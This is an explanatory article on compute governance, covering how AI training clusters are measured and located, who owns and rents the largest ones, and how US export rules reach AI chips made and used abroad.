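# Who controls the computing power behind AI: reporting, ownership and the role of the United States

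## What is an AI training cluster, and why do governments want to control it?

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised processors, wired together closely enough to work on one job. AI companies use clusters to build their most capable models, and use much the same equipment to run them for customers. The computing power a cluster supplies, and the hardware behind it, are usually called *compute*. Governments subsidise compute, count it, license it and try to keep it from rivals. In October 2022, for example, the United States barred sales of the leading AI chips to Chinese organisations. Scholars call this *compute governance*, which means using chips and clusters to observe, direct or restrict AI development.

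The United States has a special role because most of the known large clusters are there and because American rules apply to the chips in many clusters elsewhere. But a government may have no power over some clusters it knows about and be unaware of others that fall under its laws. How closely knowledge and control are linked depends first on what a cluster physically is.

### From chips to a building

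The basic component of a training cluster is the AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. A server typically holds eight such chips, and fast network links join thousands of servers. During a training run, each chip works on part of the job and constantly exchanges results with the others, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

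All of this needs electricity and cooling on an industrial scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard case for compute governance, uses the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. By March 2025, the leading machine in the dataset of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) was Colossus, owned by the American company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

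Definitions differ on where one cluster ends and another begins. Pilz and colleagues count only machines on one contiguous campus, whereas Sastry and colleagues count any amount of compute that works as a single system, even across long distances. The choice has legal consequences. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a US rule of November 2026 adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, so a company cannot stay under the limit just by splitting one job between two sites.

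### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets them by passing enormous quantities of data through the model and repeatedly correcting the weights. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called *inference*. Running a single copy takes far less hardware than training, perhaps a few dozen chips on the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues, but a popular service runs many copies at once. In total, inference uses more computing power than training. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its workload, and Google put it at 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are at best a rough guide to today's split.

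The same chips can train AI models or run them for users, so a satellite picture of a data centre does not show which it is doing. The operator has better evidence. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter companion to the 2024 paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, notes that inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve customers, while training clusters typically read data from local storage.

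### The units, and one calculation

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Colossus's 200,000 chips have a combined speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. That works out to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, roughly the rated speed of an H100.

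Because clusters mix chips of different makes and generations, analysts often convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. US export rules use another measure, *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Many chips run 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives them about the same score at either precision.

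Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100s runs for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose also that they average 40 per cent of their rated speed.

- Cluster speed: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- Size of the run: 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Both numbers appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second and general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its limits remain the best-known examples of a *compute threshold*, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies.

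### Why compute and not something else

The amount of compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. Developers kept paying for it because larger training runs reliably produced better models. Data, algorithms and skilled people matter too, so Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on four properties that, in their view, these other inputs lack or have to a lesser degree.

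Compute is *detectable* because tens of thousands of chips need a building the size of several football fields, planning permits and a grid connection. But an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres contain ordinary computers. Finding the building also does not reveal which models are inside.

Computing power is *excludable*: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and the capacity one user takes up is unavailable to anyone else. Algorithms are much harder to keep from people once they have been published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

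It is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with talent. (What a number of FLOP reveals about a model's dangers is a harder matter.)

Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration an asset that governments should preserve, because inspectors would have few factories to watch. Sastry and colleagues accept, however, that the market could change.

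Governments could instead regulate what people do with finished models, which is how most product regulation works. The case for regulating training instead is that anyone with a copy of the weights can run a model on fairly modest hardware, that thieves can steal weights, and that some harms, such as a design for a new pathogen, would spread far beyond the computer that produced them. On this view, training is the stage at which a dangerous project is still big enough to notice. The argument is good for models that need enormous training runs and weak for the rest. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and a rule strict enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch a great deal of harmless research.

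Excludability seems to me the property that most needs care, because it belongs to whoever possesses the chip.

A government that does not hold the chips has to control them through whoever does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after it is sold, notice when a middleman diverts it and block access through the cloud, but do not themselves give officials these abilities.

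The 2024 paper has nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI, a company that any such regime would regulate. Heim and colleagues raise this and call the resulting suspicion "healthy". They also stress that individual authors may not endorse every idea in the paper.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from the four properties. One is *visibility*, the ability to see who develops and uses advanced AI. One way to get it would be an international registry to which manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an AI chip. Auditors could then compare the registry with the chips on site to find any that are missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as the usual first step because, if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that their use is permitted,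 few are left for a secret project.

*Allocation* means changing who gets compute. US export controls deny it to China, while public schemes subsidize time on large clusters for university researchers. The paper acknowledges that allocation is a blunt tool either way, because officials have to judge in advance which users will do good or harm.

*Enforcement* is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of a rule. The paper's most concrete hardware example is a chip that communicates at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips and very slowly with any outside it. A buyer could use such chips for ordinary work but could not efficiently join thousands of them for a frontier training run. No such chip existed when the paper was written, and the paper describes all mechanisms of this kind as highly speculative.

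Visibility, allocation and enforcement overlap in practice. A government that cuts off a company's computing power for breaking the rules is using allocation to enforce them. Neither allocation nor enforcement works well without visibility, since a regulator cannot punish a violation it never learns of. Visibility does not depend on the other two, because a government could keep a complete register of clusters without having the power to switch any of them off.

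### Four parties to one cluster

That power depends on who the parties are and where they are located. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that building a cluster costs so much up front that AI developers often rent capacity instead. The company that computes on a cluster may have no presence in the country where it stands. The roles to distinguish are the *host* (the country where the cluster stands), the *owner*, the *user* who computes on the cluster and the *supplier* of its chips.

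Suppose a Singapore firm owns a data centre in Malaysia, has filled it with Nvidia chips and rents the capacity to a Chinese company. Each part of this hypothetical case has real counterparts in the region.

Malaysia has physical leverage as the host country because the site needs Malaysian land, power and water, and the chips cross a Malaysian border. Its government has used this leverage sparingly. In June 2025 the trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune (2025). The following month Malaysia announced permits for all exports, trans-shipments and transits of high-performance American chips, according to DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. Those permits apply to chips leaving the country,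 but the chips in this example stay there. A more relevant plan, from November 2026, would make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Singapore has jurisdiction over the owner's directors, accounts and contracts, even though the machines are in another country. Much of Singapore's role in this trade is paperwork. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there, while a senior official put the chips that physically arrived at less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. China has jurisdiction over the user, whose headquarters and managers are there. It could order the user to stop renting, but it could not make the Singapore firm keep the service running.

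The United States has the most extensive reach of the four, although neither the building nor the tenant is on its soil. It regulates Nvidia directly, and its export rules still apply to the chips after they are sold. Since November 2026, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States, which would not cover the Singapore firm.

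The same rule requires the firm to get BIS authorisation before giving the Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, even on chips it installed years ago. At 16,000 TPP per chip, that is about 750 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. On the assumptions above, it would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. American officials cannot disconnect the tenant themselves, but they can threaten the owner's future supply of chips. It is debatable whether Congress has given BIS any authority over rented computing, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's powers.

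The owner of a data centre and the buyer of the chips in it can be separate companies. Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs a computing hub in Malaysia where one tenant was Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian buyer of Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, though this has not been proven so far. Bridge removed the company from the site and brought in another cloud provider, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

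## Where are the large clusters, and who owns them?

No government publishes a complete list of AI clusters, and companies disclose only what they choose to or have to. Outsiders piece together most of the public figures. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs the largest such effort, with separate databases of data centres, chip sales, chip owners and chip imports. The 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues is only partly independent of Epoch AI, because three of its four authors worked there and Epoch AI now maintains their dataset.

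By all of these counts, most AI compute is in the United States or belongs to American companies. The counts differ more on China's share, which ranges from about 5 to 15 per cent. Much of that range comes from what the analysts chose to count, and some of it from how little they can observe.

### Finding a site and measuring it

The search for a data centre often starts with a press release, a local news story or a rumour. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and then recognised buildings that matched an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta campus in Ohio.

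Nobody can count the chips in a cluster from outside, so the best public evidence about them is companies' own statements. For example, SpaceX reported that the first cluster at Colossus 2, the Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page. The figures come from SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document a company submits to US regulators before it sells shares to the public.

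Looser statements are less reliable. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, a satellite image showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. On Epoch AI's timeline, the site's equipment did not approach a gigawatt until June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes similar gaps between announcements and visible construction at the first Colossus and at a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data-centre project.

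Permits are often a more useful source. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The application lists the number and size of the generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. But companies change their plans, and some local governments don't put permit documents online. The largest new sites also increasingly install far less backup power than they draw, so an analyst who relies on generator capacity can underestimate their size.

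Satellite images show what a company has built. Cooling units with fans, a row of generators along the building and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI uses the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives an estimate of the site's *IT power*, the power available to the computing equipment.

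The analysts counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

The method does not always work this well. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now thinks that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference sites it used to check it.

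Analysts can also check their estimates against electricity records. Grid operators announce large new connections, many of them for data centres, and analysts can compare those figures with a site's cooling equipment and generators. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Power figures are easy to misread. A whole facility's power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a "one-gigawatt" site may have only about 770 megawatts for computing. Average consumption is 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

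Two of the authors of the 2025 study, Heim and Pilz, had argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute, because they do not show the number or type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that no camera sees through the roof but defends images as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The size of the remaining problem is easy to work out. Where a company has not named its chips, Epoch AI assumes the types that the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power:

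- With H100 servers, at 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips plus 14 per cent for other equipment, it would hold about 69,000 H100s.
- At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips, it would supply about 118,000 H100-equivalents.
- At the ratio for Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, it would supply about 48,000.

An analyst who measures the power perfectly and guesses the wrong chips can thus be out by a factor of more than two.

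### Following the chips

Another approach is to estimate how many chips have been sold. Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI uses Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue to estimate how many chips of each type they sold. Nvidia has also disclosed some totals for its two latest generations. Sales figures include chips at small or unknown sites, which a satellite search would miss, but they do not show where the chips went.

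Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by combining the sales totals with company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centres (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The data-centre estimates in turn use the ownership data to guess which chips a site contains. A mistake in one database can therefore spread to the other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

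Customs records are the main evidence for shares by country, but the product codes that importers use do not cleanly isolate AI chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the US code for graphics processing units, the class of chip that includes the H100, shows far fewer imports than Nvidia's production at TSMC would imply. This is probably because the chips enter the country inside servers or graphics cards. A broader code covers the servers but may also include laptops.

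*Trade in AI-Related Products*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, uses a language model to sort detailed US trade codes by whether the goods go into AI infrastructure. By that classification, AI-related products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. Mexico and Taiwan together accounted for about half of US trade in these products. Mexico mattered for exports as well as imports, so analysts have to avoid counting the same hardware twice, as parts and as finished servers.

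According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a mismatch consistent with smuggling.

### Known clusters, and the shift to private owners

Pilz and colleagues catalogued 500 individual clusters that started up between 2019 and early 2025, each with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. As of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the clusters' combined performance and China about 15 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which had long been strong in traditional supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

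The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, and includes about half of Meta's AI clusters by performance but none of Apple's. The sample is small enough that one machine can shift national shares. Colossus made up more than a fifth of the American total and was, on paper, slightly faster than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. China's measured share rose to about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 and then fell, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this change was real or due to missing data. They are more confident about the shares for 2025, which they checked against other sources.

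Pilz and colleagues may have missed more computing power in China than elsewhere. Staff at the Federal Reserve treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little about Chinese computing is public. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a figure given at an industry conference for the country's capacity in June 2025, 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. As a rough check, that is about four times what Pilz and colleagues found for March. They expect true totals to be five to ten times their own figures, so a factor of four would not suggest that China was unusually under-counted. But the number is second-hand, and it is unclear which machines it includes.

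The evidence on private ownership is firmer. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of computing performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and projects with mixed ownership made up the rest. Governments tend to publish more about their machines than companies do, so most of the clusters missing from the data are probably private, and the true shift may be larger.

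In 2019 the leading systems included Summit and Sierra, which the US Department of Energy ran for many kinds of science. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold, as AI became a business that could attract more investment than any science budget provided.

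The shift to private ownership also left governments knowing less about the clusters. An agency that runs its own supercomputer can see who is using it and for what. With a private cluster, officials depend on what the owner tells them or on estimates made from outside, for example by counting cooling fans.

### Shares by country and by owner

Epoch AI's 2026 figures are based on sales and trade, so they cover far more of the world's chips than a list of known clusters can. According to its chip-import data, published in October, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

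At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had around a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

| Count | What it measures | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of known clusters, by location, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | Covers 10–20% of world capacity |
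| Epoch AI, chip imports | Compute added since 2022, by country | 72% | About 10% | Relies on customs codes |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Compute at the end of 2025, by owner | About 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips and does not show who rents |

The close match between 72 and 71 per cent is largely a coincidence, because the two figures describe different sets of chips. Oracle's chips on the Indonesian island of Batam, equivalent to about 84,000 H100s, count as Indonesian by location but American by owner. Conversely, a good deal of the compute in the United States belongs to companies outside the five, such as SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI.

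Part of the gap between the 15 and 10 per cent figures for China may come from the unit of measurement. The 15 per cent is a share of 16-bit performance. Pilz and colleagues also converted their data into H100-equivalents, using 8-bit performance for chips that support it. The H100 is faster at 8 bits than at 16, so a chip without that gain scores lower in H100-equivalents. The known systems came to 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. This gives China 11 per cent of the total for the three, and a little less of the world's.

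The drop in the Chinese share from 10 to 5 per cent is mostly due to smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies had a little over 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips brings the Chinese share to between 8 and 9 per cent.

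All three counts measure where chips are or who holds them, so China's share leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Developers can use those chips from China over the internet without owning them. The 5 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of what Chinese companies openly bought, but not of the computing power Chinese developers can use.

### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's list of data centres had 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Texas had 15 of them, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each. Earlier that month, the institute estimated that its list covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 78 per cent. The list is not a reliable guide to national shares, because Epoch AI concentrated on American sites at first and has since applied a lower minimum size abroad to balance it.

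The table shows the five sites with the most compute, and Horinger for comparison. The list of users comes from Epoch AI's June 2026 data.

| Site | Host | Chip owner | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee, US | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas, US | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
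| New Carlisle | Indiana, US | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio, US | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia, US | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger | Inner Mongolia, China | Huawei | Not listed | 81,000 | 170 MW |

A site in this table may contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. The figure for Colossus 2 is therefore the capacity SpaceXAI has at that site, which may be more than it can use for one training run.

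The figures also change quickly. On 27 November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and three days later its figure was a third higher. The record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a ranking from last spring is already out of date.

Huawei's Horinger data centre matters because it runs on Chinese chips, the company's own Ascend series. In early November 2026 Epoch AI put its computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2. Using the later figure for Colossus 2 lowers the share to about 5.5 per cent. Horinger has nearly 14 per cent of the American site's IT power, so each megawatt there supplies only about 40 per cent as much computing. Comparing the two sites by electricity alone would make the gap look less than half as wide as it is.

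The evidence for Horinger comes largely from overhead images, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page shows how analysts use them to decide whether a building is operational. Construction began in October 2023. Analysts judged Building 1 operational in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and coloured streaks in the image indicated that the cooling fans were turning. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but they showed no water vapour and a crane was still over the roof, so the analysts did not count it as operational. They counted it in May, when the fans were moving and cars were parked in front.

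The number of chips in the buildings is less certain. Epoch AI assumes the buildings are about 76 per cent full, the reported rate for data centres in the surrounding development zone. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meta's planned Hyperion site could have about 3.7 million by then, although construction schedules often slip.

Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's June data, but that is only about one-eleventh of Colossus 2. On the chip-import figures, the United States as a whole is ahead of China by about seven to one. The gap between the biggest sites may be wider because China spreads its chips over smaller data centres, or only because outsiders have found fewer of its large ones. Chinese sites are harder to find partly because their substations are often indoors and analysts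 have fewer permits to work from outside the United States.

### Owners and tenants

Meta's Prometheus is the only one of the five largest sites whose owner is also its sole listed user. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic has mostly relied on Google and Amazon. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also used Colossus 2, whose owner develops competing models.

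Four of the five hyperscalers (all but Meta) run large cloud businesses and rent out part of their chips, so the 71 per cent they own overstates what they use themselves. The figure is a better guide to who could cut off the supply. A handful of companies could deny compute to most of the world's leading developers, and a government with authority over those companies would need to deal with only a few of them. It would learn less from them about what their customers are doing, since developers decide for themselves what to train on the chips they rent.

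The owner of a cluster may know its tenant but not the company whose model is running, because the tenant may have customers of its own. At a site called Helios, for example, CoreWeave owns the chips and the listed user is Microsoft, which also sells cloud services to other companies.

A cluster's owner and user can also be in different countries. G42, an Emirati company, would own the chips at Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI would use them. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents by December and 2 million by the start of 2028. At Lake Mariner in New York State, G42 is instead one of the users, and the cloud company Fluidstack owns the chips.

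Data centre contracts are often secret, so a site's users can be unknown even when its size has been carefully estimated. The DayOne Nusajaya data centre in Johor, Malaysia, ranked fifth in the world by IT power on Epoch AI's list of 27 November, at 473 megawatts. The list included no owner for the site's chips, and the June data listed no user.

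## Which parts of the chip supply chain can the United States control?

Outsiders may not know who owns the chips at a site like Nusajaya, but only a few factories could have made them. American companies design most of the AI chips in use, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Washington can give orders to the American companies in this chain, but to control the steps carried out by foreign companies it relies on its claim to legal authority over foreign goods and on those companies' need for American tools and customers.

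### From a design to a server

The American designers' main Chinese rival is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chip designers lay out their circuits with specialised software, much of it from American companies. Customers need a digital key to keep using it, so the US government still has some leverage after the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) puts such keys, including those that renew an old licence, under the same controls as the software.

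The finished design goes to a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Its machines repeatedly deposit thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, print a pattern on them with light (*lithography*) and etch away the unwanted parts. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The more advanced of these are *immersion* machines, which shine the light through a film of water to print smaller features.

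Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In an older estimate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, put Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most complex logic chips (those that calculate rather than store data) at 92 per cent, and the American share at zero in 2022. The two sources probably define advanced chips differently, so the gap between their figures is a poor measure of how much production has left Taiwan.

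An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. A packaging company then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and an assembler builds the units into servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico.

| Step | Leading firms | Main source of American leverage |
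|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Most of the firms are American |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Controls on software and licence keys |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | American parts and technology, plus Dutch and Japanese licensing |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Direct control of the American firms |
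| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | American tools inside the foundries |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | American tools and direct control of Micron |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | Checks on who designed the chip |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Controls that follow the chip into the server |

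### How Washington can license a chip made in Taiwan

A country normally controls exports from its own territory. The United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology. It does so through the *foreign direct product rule*, which is actually a set of rules, each covering a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers and uses. President Trump first applied it to Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers.

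Suppose a company in Singapore designs an AI chip, has TSMC make it in Taiwan and wants to sell it to a buyer in China. No American company is a party to the sale. Washington's claim nevertheless follows in four steps:

1. The chip is fast enough to fall into the control category for advanced AI chips. An ordinary phone processor would drop out here.
2. American technology helped to make it. The chip passes this test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also passes if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. An American etching machine on TSMC's production line can be enough.
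3. The destination falls within the rule. The version for advanced chips applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept this scope in November 2026 while repealing most of the Biden-era licensing scheme known as the AI Diffusion Rule.
4. The chip is now subject to US export rules, much as if it were leaving California. Separate rules for each country decide whether it needs a licence. For China it does.

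TSMC could physically ship the chips without US approval. But BIS could then put the company on the Entity List and cut off the American machines, spare parts and software its factories need. TSMC also earns a great deal from American chip designers, so it has strong reasons to comply even when US officials cannot stop a shipment.

A factory without American technology would fall outside the rule. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assumed that no such factory could make a competitive AI chip. The preamble to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) still calls exceeding the performance limits "extremely challenging" without American technology, software and tools. This is the agency's assessment of its own policy, and it will hold only as long as China cannot build those tools itself.

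US rules can also cover a foreign product because it contains American parts. Officials add up the value of those parts and normally don't restrict the product if their share is small. During Trump's first term, ASML was due to deliver an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine had too little American content for the United States to block the sale, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

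### Who has to prove what a chip can do?

BIS can apply the foreign direct product rule to a chip only if somebody notices that the chip exceeds the performance limit. A foundry makes what its customer designs, and the customer may lie about the design. From 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as suspicious, whatever the customer claimed. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit.

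Customers could also get around the controls by ordering a chip with just under 50 billion transistors from the foundry, then paying a different company to package it into a product above the limit. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from examining confidential design files, and even with those files it can be hard to work out how fast a chip will be. BIS also reported persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) refers to TSMC's "secret pipeline to China".

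The foundry rule of January 2025 requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, which needs a licence to go anywhere in the world. They can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is *approved*, meaning that it applied to BIS and a government committee put it on a published list, or *authorised*, meaning that it meets criteria set out in the rule. Otherwise, they can overcome it only if the foundry or an approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms that it has few enough transistors.

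BIS chose this test because a foundry can check the facts the test requires. The foundry knows which production process it used, and it can get the transistor count from the packaging company. It needs a licence for any chip that nobody can show is harmless, so BIS does not need to know what every chip can do. The rule also improved reporting on newer customers, who may pose a higher risk of diversion.

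In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer is in a country where advanced chips require a licence. The location of the designer's parent company also matters, according to Morrison Foerster. A firm can therefore no longer avoid scrutiny just by having its chips made and packaged in a third country.

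The change also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a designer can be authorised only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country on one of two US lists of partners. Israel is on neither list, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them by name.

At the end of the supply chain, the November rule covers finished servers that contain the chips. Its control on foreign data centres applies to foreign-made products containing the chips, even if the American share of a product's value is small.

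### Machines, memory and the governments behind them

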